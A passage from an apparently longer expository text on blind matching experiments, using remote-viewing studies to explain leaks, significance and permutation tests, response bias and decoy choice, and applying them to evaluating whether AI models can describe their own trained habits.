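If that account is correct, it rules out leaks through the handling of materials. But it was the fifth version of events, and no two of the five agreed on who had selected the targets and who had handled the materials. May at first remembered judging from the original sheets. Utts had relied on May's memory for some of the safeguards she endorsed. He had said, for example, that he had no contact with the man in Pennsylvania, but he later said that they had met about three times a year.

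The third possible leak was conversation. Staff who worked on the experiment had offices a few metres from May's and often spoke with him. They had agreed not to discuss experiments in progress, and May would have noticed an obvious slip. But someone who knew that a certain picture had been the target several times might have brought up related subjects without meaning to, and nobody can now find out whether this happened.

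The fourth leak involved the order of judging. May ranked the trials in random order, in batches of about ten, and the describers had received feedback after each trial. Wiseman and Milton imagine a describer whose first target is a waterfall. Still thinking of it, the describer draws a waterfall on the second trial, but the target is a mountain. On the third trial the describer draws the mountain, and the target is a camel. These drawings don't help a judge who works in the original order. But a judge who starts with the third trial sees a drawing of a mountain, and then finds a mountain among the five candidates for the second trial. The waterfall drawn on the second trial then helps the judge pick the target for the first. The describer thus scores two hits out of three by drawing the previous trial's target.

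A judge would notice copies this blatant, but might respond to fainter traces without recognising them. In 1979, 13 years before SAIC ran the experiment, Kennedy warned about this and recommended judging such trials in their original order.

Wiseman and Milton found possible leaks but didn't claim to show that information had passed through them. They considered the experiment better than many others of its kind. However, Hyman suspected an unidentified flaw, and the conversation and order leaks are two specific candidates. Judging the responses again could test both. Someone who doesn't know the targets would copy the responses onto clean sheets, and an isolated judge would rank them in their original order.

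### How the same leaks arise with AI models

The supplier example, in which a blind judge matches each model's reply to that model's habit of favouring one supplier, has most of the same leaks. If the question to one model mentions office chairs because its supplier sells them, the reply will probably mention chairs too. The judge can then match the reply to the habit even if the model has revealed nothing about it.

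File names can reveal the matches, as Hammid's dates did. If the evaluator saves a reply under the supplier's name and passes the whole file to a language-model judge, the name becomes part of the judge's input. An evaluator who lists both the replies and the habits in the order of training also gives away the matches, which was SRI's mistake with the Price list. The experiment and its answers may even be in the judge model's training data. Tart faced a similar risk when he looked for a judge who hadn't read about Price.

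Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured leaks of this kind in an existing method for interpreting language models. While a language model processes a text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. To learn what these contain, some researchers feed them to a second model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. The verbalizer is the describer, and the hidden target is something in the first model's internal state. But activations also preserve much of the text the first model has just read, so a verbalizer may simply recover that text and answer from its own general knowledge.

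The team first used a test from earlier research, with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared two verbalization methods with a baseline, a copy of the same model that was given only the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% of questions correctly on average. LIT, which trains the verbalizer to read activations, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes, which involves no training, scored 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both. LIT did better than the baseline on a few kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays, but a good overall score on this test isn't evidence that a method extracts anything beyond what is in the text.

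The next experiment showed that the original text could be recovered from the activations. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct it, then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again got about 64% right.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the first model had learned, so they invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained it on their biographies. In one version, the details fitted the stereotypes that a name suggests, and LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the first model had learned. With invented names and invented details, both methods scored zero on every question.

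They also tested the reverse arrangement, in which only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people, so a faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report. Averaged over the six kinds of question, LIT still got about 27% right and Patchscopes 37%. Scores were no higher when the first model had also learned the facts that the verbalizer was supposed to read from it, with LIT averaging 24% and Patchscopes 35%.

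These experiments used two small models and mostly short factual questions, so they don't show that every verbalizer fails. The zero scores may also have occurred because the facts were hard for any method to read from the activations. In a related test with a limited range of answers, a simple statistical classifier trained directly on the activations got only 18% to 38% right. The baseline result doesn't depend on this, because there is no evidence that a method needs the activations if it scores no better than a reader of the original text.

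### Testing for leaks

Remote judging suggests a control for any blind matching experiment, in which a judge who gets everything except the description should score at chance. This judge receives the instructions, the candidates in their actual order, the labels and file names, and any remarks in the transcript that aren't part of the description. If this judge beats chance, the ordinary judges may have used the same cues. The Hammid series clearly fails this test, with totals of 8 to 10 where chance predicts 21.

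The control judge should know that the task is to find leaks. Tart's warning about unskilled and unmotivated judges applies here too, since a careless control judge will score at chance whether or not there is a leak. The test also needs enough trials to detect a small leak. Three judges and six transcripts were enough for the Hammid series only because it had so many cues.

Even a diligent control judge, who never sees the descriptions, will miss leaks inside them, such as which earlier targets the describer avoided. The text-only baseline of Li and colleagues suggests a second control, in which the *describer* gets everything except access to the target. In the supplier example, the evaluator would put the same questions to copies of the model that have no trained habit. If a judge can still match their replies to the suppliers, the questions are revealing the answers. The evaluator should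 also start a new conversation for each trial, because a model that can see its earlier answers and the correct solutions knows the earlier targets, as Price did after visiting them.

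## Working out whether the matches beat chance

A judge with no useful information will get some matches right by luck. A significance test gives the probability, called the *p-value*, that luck alone would do at least as well as the judge did. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. The calculation depends on how the experimenter drew the targets and which answers the rules allowed the judge to give.

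### Counting correct pairs

With n transcripts and n places, direct matching allows n! pairings (n factorial, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three places and 362,880 for nine. If the transcripts contain no information about their targets, every pairing is equally likely to be correct, so the p-value can be calculated by counting pairings.

To count the pairings with exactly m correct pairs, first choose which m pairs are correct. There are C(n, m) ways to do this, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m things out of n. The other n − m transcripts must then all go to wrong places. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a derangement. Two transcripts have one derangement (swap them), three have two, and four have nine. If D(k) is the number of derangements of k transcripts, then

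P(exactly m correct) = C(n, m) × D(n − m) / n!

Larger values of D follow from smaller ones by the rule D(k) = (k − 1) × (D(k − 1) + D(k − 2)), starting from D(0) = 1 and D(1) = 0.

The worked example in the SRI protocol has five correct pairs out of nine. There are 126 ways to choose the five and nine ways to pair the other four so that none is correct. This means 1,134 of the 362,880 possible pairings have *exactly* five correct pairs, a probability of 0.003125, which is the figure that Puthoff and Targ print. But a significance test needs the probability of five *or more*, because six correct pairs would have been even stronger evidence. A further 168 pairings have six correct pairs, 36 have seven, none has eight and one has all nine. This brings the total to 1,339 and the p-value to 0.0037. The error makes little difference here because chance rarely produces more than five correct pairs.

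The number of places has little effect on these probabilities. In the protocol's table, four or more correct pairs is significant for any number of places. The p-value for four or more correct pairs is 0.019 with nine places and, to three decimal places, the same with a hundred. Yet a judge who gets four pairs right has placed 44% of the transcripts correctly when there are nine places and only 4% when there are a hundred. An evaluator should therefore report the hit rate as well as the p-value.

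### Adding up ranks

The protocol's example of rank ordering has five places and a sum of ranks of 9. If the transcripts are uninformative, the correct transcript is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth at each place. If the ranks at different places are also independent, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely combinations of ranks.

A perfect total is 5, so a total of 9 or lower means at most four points of error spread over five places. There is one way to have no error, 5 ways to have one point, 15 ways to have two, 35 ways to have three and 70 ways to have four. These add up to 126 of the 3,125 possible combinations, a probability of 0.0403, which agrees with the printed table. This table already includes all lower totals, unlike the one for direct matching.

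The same counting gives a short formula. For n places and a sum of ranks s smaller than 2n,

P(s or lower) = C(s, n) / nⁿ

For larger totals, the formula would also count impossible ranks, such as sixth out of five, which have to be subtracted. With nine places, Price's total of 16 gives 11,440/387,420,489, or 2.95 × 10⁻⁵, and Hammid's total of 13 gives 715/387,420,489, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. These are the probabilities that SRI published in 1976, so the arithmetic was right, but the assumption of independence is doubtful.

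### When ranks or targets depend on one another

Suppose there are two places and two transcripts. The formula gives a perfect score a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if one judge ranks the transcripts at both places and puts a different one first at each, the first choices are either both right or both wrong. The judge would then get a perfect score by luck half the time, twice as often as the formula predicts.

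The error grows with the number of places. With nine, the formula gives a perfect score a probability of 1 in 387 million. For a judge who puts a different transcript first at each place, the true probability is 1 in 362,880, about a thousand times higher. The error is smaller for less extreme scores. When SRI recalculated Price's result without assuming independence, the probability only tripled.

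Separate judges for each place, as the 1978 protocol requires, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because each transcript still belongs to only one place. If both judges in the two-place case like transcript A best, perhaps because it is longer, one must be right and the other wrong, so a perfect score is impossible. Here the formula makes the result look less impressive than it should. The formula is right on average if the judges' preferences are unrelated, but they may not be.

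Marks, SRI's main critic, also assumed that the ranks were independent. He gave p-values of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.005 for his three remote judges of the Hammid series. The formula for independent ranks gives 0.0006, 0.0006 and 0.0045, so he seems to have used it and rounded up. But each judge had ranked the transcripts for all six places, so the ranks may not have been independent.

A similar mistake is to treat trials as independent when they share one set of pictures and no picture can be the target twice. Suppose an experimenter uses four pictures once each over four trials, and the judge names a different picture each time. There are 24 possible orders, so the probability of getting four hits by chance is 1 in 24. If the trials were independent, it would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. In the Psi Encyclopedia, Kennedy explains that the average number of hits is the same in both designs, but that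 the number can vary more when targets can't repeat. The usual tests therefore tend to give p-values that are too small. He adds that researchers had recognised the problem in the 1970s, citing a 1977 chapter by Donald Burdick and Edward Kelly, but that later experimenters rarely knew this literature.

The size of the error depends on the answers as well as the targets. In *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, the statistician and magician Persi Diaconis describes the equivalent case with a pack of 52 cards. Someone who names the same card 52 times will be right exactly once. The number of hits varies most when the guesser names every card once. Unfortunately, sensible judges do the same when they know that each target occurs only once, since they have no reason to choose one twice.

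### A permutation test on Price's ratings

A permutation test avoids the assumption of independence. It keeps the judge's answers fixed and compares the score under the correct pairing with the score under every other possible pairing. If the judge favored one transcript throughout, or never put the same transcript first twice, that habit affects all the scores alike. Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect*, also by Kennedy, recommends this kind of test, partly because it works for ratings on a scale such as 1 to 100, which don't follow any standard mathematical model. When there are too many possibilities to list, a computer can draw new random targets 10,000 to 50,000 times, using the experiment's procedure, and count how often the score is at least as high as the real one.

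Price's series is small enough to work out by hand. The table shows the ratings, from 0 to 100, that Tart's judge gave after Tart had edited the transcripts. Pairs not in the table were rated zero.

| Place | Rating of right transcript | Wrong transcripts rated above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Radio telescope | 100 | Toll plaza: 10 |
| Bridge toll plaza | 0 | Hoover Tower: 1 |
| Nature reserve | 100 | Marina: 15 |
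| Arts and crafts plaza | 100 | None |
| Hoover Tower | 50 | None |
| Swimming pool complex | 20 | None |
| Catholic church | 0 | Toll plaza: 80; Hoover Tower: 5 |
| Marina | 100 | Swimming pool: 15 |
| Drive-in theatre | 80 | Toll plaza: 40 |

The ratings of the right transcripts add up to 550. The average total over all 362,880 pairings is about 80, because most of the 81 ratings are zeros. The next step is to count the pairings that total 550 or more.

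A pairing that totals at least 550 is within 80 points of the maximum, 630. It must therefore match the telescope, nature reserve, arts plaza and marina with their own transcripts, since changing any one of these matches would leave the total at least 85 points below the maximum. These four matches contribute 400 points, so the other five must contribute at least 150. There are 120 ways to pair the remaining five places and transcripts to check against that threshold.

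Six pairings do this by giving the church the toll plaza transcript, for 80 points, and the drive-in its own, for another 80. Those 160 points are enough, so the other three transcripts can go to the other three places in any order. The correct pairing is the seventh. The eighth, which also totals exactly 550, gives the toll plaza transcript to the church, the church transcript to the drive-in and the drive-in transcript to the toll plaza.

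Eight pairings out of 362,880 gives a p-value of 0.000022, or 1 in 45,360. If only the judge's highest rating at each place had counted, 16 pairings would have done at least as well as the correct one. Using the full ratings therefore halved the p-value, which supports Tart's view that ratings are more sensitive than first places, though only slightly more in this case.

### Why the published probability was too small

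Tart published a p-value below 10⁻⁹. No test that compares the correct pairing with other pairings of these nine places can produce a value that small. The p-value in such a test is the share of all 362,880 possible pairings that score at least as high as the correct one, and that share includes the correct pairing itself. Even if the judge had given 100 to every correct pair and 0 to every other, the p-value would have been 1/362,880, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The published figure is more than 2,700 times smaller.

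Tart used a method that J. G. Pratt and W. R. Birge published in 1948. He doesn't show his working, but a normal distribution (bell curve) gives nearly the same answer. Over all pairings, the totals have a mean of 79.6 and a standard deviation of 77.6. The total for the correct pairing is 6.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the area under the curve beyond that point is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The approximation works well for many trials and moderate scores. With nine trials, it is inaccurate far from the mean, because the curve has no upper limit, while the real totals can't exceed 630.

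The same limit applies to the five transcripts that Marks and Kammann had given to their own judges. Tart took his judge's ratings for those five and reported a p-value of 0.005. Five transcripts can be matched to five targets in 120 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.0083.

Neither error turns a chance result into a significant one. According to Utts (1991), in *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology*, John Coover, who studied telepathy at Stanford in the 1910s, required a p-value of 0.0000221 before he would rule out chance. The corrected figure for the Price series just meets even that strict standard. But someone who believes the odds against chance are a billion to one may wrongly think nine trials have settled the question.

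A larger set of places could have lowered the limit. If the judge had rated each transcript against every place in SRI's pool, a test could have compared the actual result with the results for other places the random draw might have picked. The judge rated only the nine places the team visited, so the available data only allow a test that reshuffles those nine.

In a paper in *Research in Parapsychology 1978* (Roll, 1979), Wilfried Kugel of the Technical University in Berlin described a similar limit for comparisons between two groups. A permutation test that divides people into two equal groups needs at least six people to reach a significance level of 0.05, ten to reach 0.01 and fourteen to reach 0.001. Direct matching needs at least four, five and seven places to reach the same levels, and reaches them with those numbers only if every match is correct.

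### What a small p-value leaves open

The p-value is the probability of the score *if* only luck is at work. Marks's remote judges reached p-values of 0.005 or lower without reading any of Hammid's descriptions, and the cues explained their scores better than luck did. Utts recounts that the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth analysed early telepathy data in 1885 and put the probability against chance at 0.99996, but cautioned that "the calculus is silent as to the nature of that agency", which might be an illusion or an extraordinary law.

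Diaconis went further and argued that nobody should take pure luck seriously as an explanation for the results of a badly controlled experiment, so rejecting it isn't of much interest. He illustrated this with a pack of 52 cards. Without any information, a guesser gets one card right on average. If the experimenter shows each card after the guess, someone who always names a card still in the pack will average about 4.5. An attentive guesser should then expect a score of four or five, which would be significant by the formula for direct matching.

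In card-guessing tests, a statistician can correct for what the guesser learns along the way. Diaconis and Ronald Graham proposed working out the probability that each guess is right, given what the guesser has learned so far, and subtracting the sum of these probabilities from the number of hits. In one example with ten cards, the guesser learned after each guess only whether it was right. She got three right, and the ten probabilities add up to 1.09, so her score was 1.91 above chance.

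Correcting the probability of a chance match for what the guesser learned requires knowing exactly what that was. Nobody can say how much the remarks about earlier targets in SRI's transcripts changed the probability of each match. Diaconis concluded that such remarks made it impossible to analyze the results.

A permutation test doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that the describer would have said the same things if the targets had come in a different order. A describer who avoids fountains today because yesterday's target was a fountain would have said something else if the order had been different, so the shuffled pairings don't show what chance would have produced.

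A p-value also becomes misleading when researchers choose the score after seeing the results. Utts describes a simulation in which Hyman applied four common scoring methods to free-response experiments. If an experiment counted as successful when at least one of the four reached the 0.05 level, luck alone would produce a success 22% of the time. The formulas don't account for choices like SRI's change of main score for the Price series. An evaluator should pick the score and the number of trials before judging begins.

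### Planning a test of an AI model

In the supplier example, suppose an evaluator trains 100 copies of a model. For each copy, the evaluator lists four suppliers and picks one at random for the copy to favour. A blind judge then reads the copy's account of its habits and guesses which of the four suppliers it favours. The pick has to be random because if the evaluator always chose the best-known supplier, a judge who did the same would score 100% without reading any of the accounts.

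Because each copy has its own list and its own random pick, the trials are independent, and a judge without information has a 1 in 4 chance on each. The probability of exactly k hits in N trials is

P(exactly k hits) = C(N, k) × (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of hits by chance. It is the sum of the binomial probabilities from that number up to N, the number of targets. With 100 targets and a one-in-four chance of a hit on each, the expected number of hits by chance is 25. The p-value is 0.069 for 32 hits and 0.045 for 33, so the evaluator needs at least 33 hits to get a p-value below 0.05.

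The next step is to calculate the test's *power*, the probability that it will reach this threshold if the replies do contain information. If the judge's true hit rate is 40%, 100 targets are plenty, because they give a power of 94%. If the true rate is one in three, the power is only 57%, so the test has a 43% chance of missing the effect. With 200 targets, the threshold is 61 hits and the power for a one-in-three rate rises to about 82%.

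Parapsychologists have often run too few trials to detect a small effect reliably. Palmer (1986), in *An Evaluative Report on the Current Status of Parapsychology*, notes that free descriptions reduce statistical power so much that a single session can rarely produce a significant result. With four candidates, one hit has a p-value of 0.25, and two hits out of two have a p-value of 0.06. Utts looked at the ganzfeld experiments, in which a person describes a hidden picture while wearing halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and listening to white noise. Half of the experiments that reported direct hits had 28 trials or fewer. If the true hit rate were 33% instead of the 25% expected by chance, an experiment with 28 trials would have only an 18% chance of detecting the effect.

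Small evaluations of models have the same problem. If a judge gets 9 replies out of 28 right, the evaluator can't conclude that the model is unable to describe its habit. Combining small tests helps if the evaluator includes all of them. Utts asked an audience to compare two imaginary professors who tested the same theory. Professor A ran two experiments with 100 trials each and got 33 and 36 hits. Professor B ran ten small ones and got 71 hits in 200 trials. About 20 people thought A had demonstrated the theory and only one thought B had, although B had more hits and the lower combined p-value (0.0006 against 0.0017).

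Showing the same reply to a language-model judge several times does not add independent trials. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 targets and shows the judge each reply five times, collecting 500 verdicts. If the judge gives the same answer every time and is right about 31 of the 100 targets, the p-value is 0.10. Counting this as 155 hits out of 500 makes the p-value appear to be about 0.001, although the extra calls added no information.

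Parapsychologists call this the stacking effect. In Kennedy's example in the Psi Encyclopedia, three people guess which of two targets an experimenter has drawn, and all three give the same answer because they have heard the same rumour. They are all right half the time, whereas three people with separate targets would all be right only one time in eight. The answers from several judges of one description, or from several calls to one judge, are correlated in the same way.

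Repeated calls can still be useful if the judge's answers vary, because an average is steadier than a single verdict. The evaluator should combine the five verdicts into one result per target before testing. A majority vote is simplest, but it ignores the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. Adding up the judge's ratings for each candidate over all five calls is more sensitive. A computer can then pick one of the four candidates in each set at random to stand in as the right answer, and add up the ratings of those picks. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the total is at least as high as the real one.

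The same caution applies to repeated replies. If the evaluator trains five models, each with a different habit, and collects 20 replies from each, there are 100 replies but only five targets. When the five habits serve as one another's decoys, there are 120 ways to assign them to the models, so even perfect matching can't give a p-value below 0.0083. Extra replies may help the judge recognise each habit, but lowering that limit requires more models, each with its own habit.

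## Vague descriptions, habitual answers and the choice of decoys

A significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the descriptions may still contain very little information. Some may be so general that they fit every target. A describer may give the same favourite answer on every trial. The decoys may differ so much from the target that a crude hint is enough to pick it out. Matching corrects for vague descriptions, but it corrects for favourite answers only if the experimenter draws a new random target for each description. It doesn't correct for easy decoys, which raise the hit rate.

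### A transcript that fitted almost every place

In *Failures to Replicate Remote-Viewing Using Psychic Subjects*, Karnes, Susman and colleagues tested eight people in Denver who considered themselves psychic. They worked in pairs and completed 16 trials, each at a different place. One partner visited the place while the other described it. Four judges for each place read the visitor's impressions, watched a film the visitor had taken and went to see the place. Each judge picked the eight transcripts out of 16 that fitted best and ranked them. Random choices by 64 judges would include the right transcript 32 times on average. The judges included it 25 times.

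One trial still looked like a success, but this meant almost nothing because nearly all the judges picked its transcript, whatever their target. The trial's target was a pedestrian overpass, and the four judges there ranked the right transcript first, first, first and fourth. Of the 60 judges at the other places, 58 also picked this transcript, a kind of wrong choice that psychologists call a *false alarm*. When judges picked it, they gave it an average rank of 2.54, compared with 4.76 for the other transcripts. The transcript had a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 97%.

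Such a transcript does not change the expected overall score. Suppose all 64 judges pick it. The four at the overpass then score four hits, where chance predicts two. But the other 60 have each spent one of their eight choices on a wrong transcript. They have seven left for the remaining 15, so together they score 28 hits on average instead of 30, and the expected total is still 32.

This protection works only for the whole series. A researcher who published the overpass trial alone would appear to have a striking case of remote viewing. Karnes and colleagues presented the trial as a warning against selective quotation.

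### Favourite answers

*Response bias* is a describer's habit of saying certain things whatever the target is. Suppose there are ten minerals, and a describer says "clear crystal" on every trial. If the judge always matches this to salt, the describer scores a hit whenever salt is the target. If the experimenter draws a mineral at random each time, that will happen in one trial in ten on average, and the usual calculation of chance is correct. If the experimenter chooses the minerals and picks salt more often than that, the score rises even though the describer knows nothing about the targets.

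In the Price and Hammid series at SRI, each place was the target only once. A describer who gave the same description every time could expect at most one hit in nine, so a fixed habit can't explain those scores.

Choosing targets at random gives less protection when many people describe the same target. In *Preliminary experiments in group "Remote viewing"* (1976), Whitson, Bogart and colleagues asked two university art classes to draw an unknown place, and judges compared the drawings with slides of ten places. According to Marks, the 27 drawings from the first class tended to resemble a bicycle tunnel, which was the target, and the 14 from the second class tended to resemble a place that was not the target. Whitson and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.03 and called the results encouraging but not conclusive.

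Students in one class may draw similar things for ordinary reasons, such as a recent lesson on perspective, so the stacking effect applies to their drawings. If each class favours one of the ten slides, there is a 19% chance that at least one class's favourite is its target. This calculation ignores how strongly each class favoured its slide, but the experiment had only two targets, however many drawings the students made.

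An experimenter can check for such a leaning with a *mismatched baseline*, by deliberately scoring descriptions against the wrong targets. For example, the experimenter could compare the second class's drawings with the bicycle tunnel. If they resembled it as closely as the first class's drawings did, the tunnel would be a place that art students' drawings tend to resemble. The second class's preference for a different slide counts against that explanation, but the first class could still have had a habit of its own.

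In 1979, Edward Karnes and Ellen Susman ran an experiment that controlled for guessing habits. Student describers had to pick the target from photographs of possible places, and a control condition measured how often people guessed each place regardless of the target. Karnes and colleagues later summarised this experiment and a follow-up, reporting that hits tended to occur on places that people also often guessed wrongly, or to come from judges who guessed more freely.

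Puthoff objected that describers are the worst judges of their own impressions, that choosing among photographs encourages analysis, and that the control did not measure guessing properly. The follow-up therefore used SRI's procedure, with independent judges as well, and again found no more hits than chance. Since neither experiment had an excess of hits, response bias explained only *which* trials were hits, and these studies can't show that it caused other laboratories' positive results.

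### The minerals experiment

The best-known dispute over response bias concerns an experiment with real minerals. Vallee, Hastings and Askevold (1976), in *Remote viewing experiments through computer conferencing*, had 12 people in the United States and Canada type descriptions of ten mineral samples into a computer network. (Hastings was the judge of SRI's Price series.)

Five judges then compared 33 transcripts with the samples. For each transcript, a judge could divide 100 points among the samples, or give none. Vallee and colleagues added up the judges' points and took the sample with the highest total as the panel's answer. The panel was right 8 times, compared with 3.3 expected by chance.

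They wrote that chance would produce this result less than once in 100 attempts. That is true of *exactly* eight hits, which have a probability of 0.00997, but a significance test uses the probability of eight or more, which is 0.014. SRI's table for direct matching contains the same mistake. A second test used all the percentages instead of only the highest total and gave 0.08, which isn't significant.

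Marks found that three of the eight hits came from opals and two from salt. He then counted how often the judges had matched descriptions to these two minerals when the target was something else.

| Target | Trials | Correct matches | Matches to opals or salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opals or salt | 10 | 5 | At least 5 |
| Another mineral | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| **All trials** | **33** | **8** | **At least 13** |

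If the matches had been spread evenly across the ten minerals, any two would have received about 20% of them. Opals and salt received at least 39%. Someone who tries to imagine an unknown mineral may well think of a crystal, and the judges would have matched many descriptions of crystals to these two samples.

Descriptions matched the correct mineral in 50% of the trials with opals or salt as the target, and matched one of the two in 35% of the other trials. Marks compared these figures and concluded that little was left after accounting for response bias. However, the 35% counts matches to either mineral, while the 50% counts only matches to the right one. The eight matches in the 23 other trials average four per mineral, or 17%. At that rate, a describer would score about 1.7 hits in the ten opal and salt trials, and fewer than three even if all eight matches had been to the same mineral,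 compared with the five actually scored.

The same reasoning gives a chance score for the whole experiment. In the 23 trials with other targets, 15 descriptions matched one of the remaining eight minerals, so luck would produce about 1.9 hits. Adding the earlier 1.7 brings the expected score to 3.6, compared with 3.3 without response bias, so the bias leaves most of the excess unexplained.

Marks's other comparison supports him better. Opals and salt had an average rank of 2.80 when they were targets and 2.96 when they weren't. Ranking ten minerals at random would give an average of 5.5. By this measure, the descriptions fitted the two minerals almost equally well whether or not they were the targets. Unlike the first-place count, the average rank reflects how far from first place the minerals were in the other trials.

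So the habit was real, but it explains less of the score than Marks thought. The experiment is weak for other reasons. The result is significant by one measure and not by another. For the other eight minerals, the judges got 3 out of 23 right, and they would do at least that well by chance 41% of the time. Marks also noted that the report gave results for only six of the 12 participants. With 33 transcripts and only ten samples, several transcripts must have shared a target. If they described the same random draw, they were not independent.

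### How the decoys determine the hit rate

Vallee and colleagues found that describers were most often right about a sample's colour, shape and relative weight, whether it contained crystals, and how it had formed. They were usually wrong about its size, location and exact substance. The researchers therefore recommended that future experiments use samples that differ widely in the features people seemed to perceive best. This is a sensible way to detect a faint effect, but it would also raise the hit rate even if the descriptions were no better.

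To calculate the size of this effect, suppose all possible targets fall into C equally common categories and a description reveals only the target's category. The judge sees K randomly drawn candidates, each equally likely to be the target. The judge rules out every candidate from the wrong category and guesses among the rest.

If three candidates are churches, for example, the judge has a one in three chance when the target is a church. Adding up these chances over the three churches gives one. The same is true of every category that appears among the candidates, so the hit rate is the number of categories that appear, divided by K. A particular category is missing from all K candidates with probability (1 − 1/C)ᴷ. On average, then, C × (1 − (1 − 1/C)ᴷ) categories appear, and

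P(hit) = (C/K) × (1 − (1 − 1/C)ᴷ)

With ten categories, this gives the following hit rates.

| Candidates | Hit rate by luck | Hit rate if only the category is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

The descriptions are equally informative in every row. With two candidates, the decoy comes from a different category nine times out of ten, so knowing the category is nearly always enough. With 100 candidates, about ten belong to the right category, and the judge has to guess among them.

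A 95% hit rate can therefore come from a description that contains no more information than a single word. An evaluator can test for this by giving judges the same descriptions with increasingly large sets of candidates. If the hit rate falls as the table predicts, the descriptions probably reveal little more than the category. Descriptions that identify the exact target would keep their high hit rate.

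### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found this problem in research that uses brain scans to try to recreate what a person is seeing. They re-examined two methods that translate a scan into numerical summaries of the picture the person saw, including its meaning, and then give these summaries to an image generator. Both methods had produced realistic pictures from the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of scans of people looking at photographs.

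The many photographs formed only about 40 clusters, each of which could be summed up in a word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The same clusters appeared in both the training and test pictures. If a method recognised only "giraffe", the generator would still produce a convincing giraffe, whether or not it looked like the one in the photograph.

Researchers often score such methods by *pairwise identification*, which asks whether the output is closer to the right picture than to one other picture from the test set. This is blind matching with a single decoy and a computer as judge. Shirakawa and colleagues worked out the expected score for a method that can't distinguish pictures within a category:

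Accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

Here k is the number of categories, and q is the accuracy when the two pictures come from different categories. If q is 1, the score is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten, the same as the previous formula gives for K = 2. If the method recognises categories imperfectly and q is 0.8, it would still score 77% with ten categories.

To test the methods on something new, the team removed one cluster at a time from the training pictures. For example, they trained a method without skiing pictures, then tested it on scans of people looking at skiing. When the computer had to choose among all 40 clusters, it often failed to choose the right one even once. Yet pairwise identification often stayed above chance. This is possible because a prediction can be nearer to some other cluster than to skiing and still be nearer to skiing than to a randomly chosen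 picture, such as one of a pizza.

The team also ran a much harder test, comparing each prediction with the right picture and all 8,859 training pictures. Predictions based on summaries of meaning matched the right picture almost 0% of the time. The formula for K candidates gives about 0.5% for a prediction that reveals only which of 40 equal clusters the picture belongs to, so knowledge of the category alone would produce roughly this result. An older method, which used features closer to the picture's visual details, did moderately well on the same test, so the scans did contain finer information.

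One of the two methods had another problem, because its developers had generated five images for each scan and shown the one most similar to the real photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues scrambled the brain data so that it no longer contained information about the photographs, picked the best of five images in the same way, and still got convincing results. Using the target to choose among outputs leaks information about it, even if the judging afterwards is blind.

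### One true detail among twenty false ones

A statement's effect on the chance of a correct match depends on how well it fits the target compared with the decoys. A true statement that fits the decoys just as well doesn't raise the chance, and a false one that fits no decoy better than the target doesn't lower it.

One of the salt transcripts in the minerals experiment mentioned a clear crystal formed by "dripping and evaporation" and placed its origin in northern Nevada. The sample came from southern Nevada, but this mistake could mislead a judge only if another of the ten samples came from the north. Price described water tanks that did not exist, but this error did no harm because none of the other eight places fit his description of two large pools better.

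Suppose one of the models trained to favour particular suppliers produces 21 statements about its own habits. Twenty are false, such as that it avoids foreign firms and never recommends the cheapest product, but the other correctly names the supplier it favours. A blind judge will easily match this reply to the model. A second model's reply, that it favours one supplier because of its training, is true. This reply describes the model's behaviour much better, but it is equally true of all the other models, so the judge can only guess.

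Matching measures how well descriptions distinguish between targets, not whether they are true. An evaluator who reads the hit rate as a measure of honesty would trust the first model, although 95% of its statements were false, and would dismiss the second.

False details are a particular problem when a computer can produce them easily. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that people used to have good reason to trust a realistic reconstruction, because realistic images were hard to make and a method that produced one had probably captured something real. Suppose 10% of reconstructions are faithful, and all of them look realistic. If 20% of all reconstructions look realistic, half of the realistic ones are faithful. If an image generator raises the realistic share to 90%, only 11% of the realistic ones are faithful.

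The same reasoning applies to language models, which can write fluent, specific answers whether or not they know anything about the target. Even a long list of precise details is evidence that the model has access to the answer only if it helps a judge distinguish the candidates.

### Choosing candidates and counting errors

The most direct way to fix easy decoys is to use ones more similar to the target. If every candidate supplier sells office chairs, a reply that gives only the product category no longer helps the judge. The evaluator should assemble the whole set first, then draw the target from it at random. Choosing the target first and then looking for similar decoys may give the answer away, because the target will be the one that all the others resemble.

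If the target and all the decoys are office-chair suppliers, a model that can identify what its supplier sells, but not which supplier it is, would score at chance, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model has no information about the supplier. It is better to run two tests and report both hit rates. One uses candidates from different categories to check whether the replies reveal the category, and the other uses candidates from the same category to check whether they reveal anything more.

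The 1978 protocol by Puthoff and Targ included several places of each type to keep describers uncertain about the target. This also supplied some close decoys.

Returning used targets to the pool, as they prefer, helps with response bias. When every target can come up again, a describer's favourite answer has the same chance of being right on every trial. Each description also needs a separately drawn target. The evaluator should publish how often judges chose each candidate when it was the target and how often when it wasn't. Marks needed such figures to find the bias towards opals and salt.

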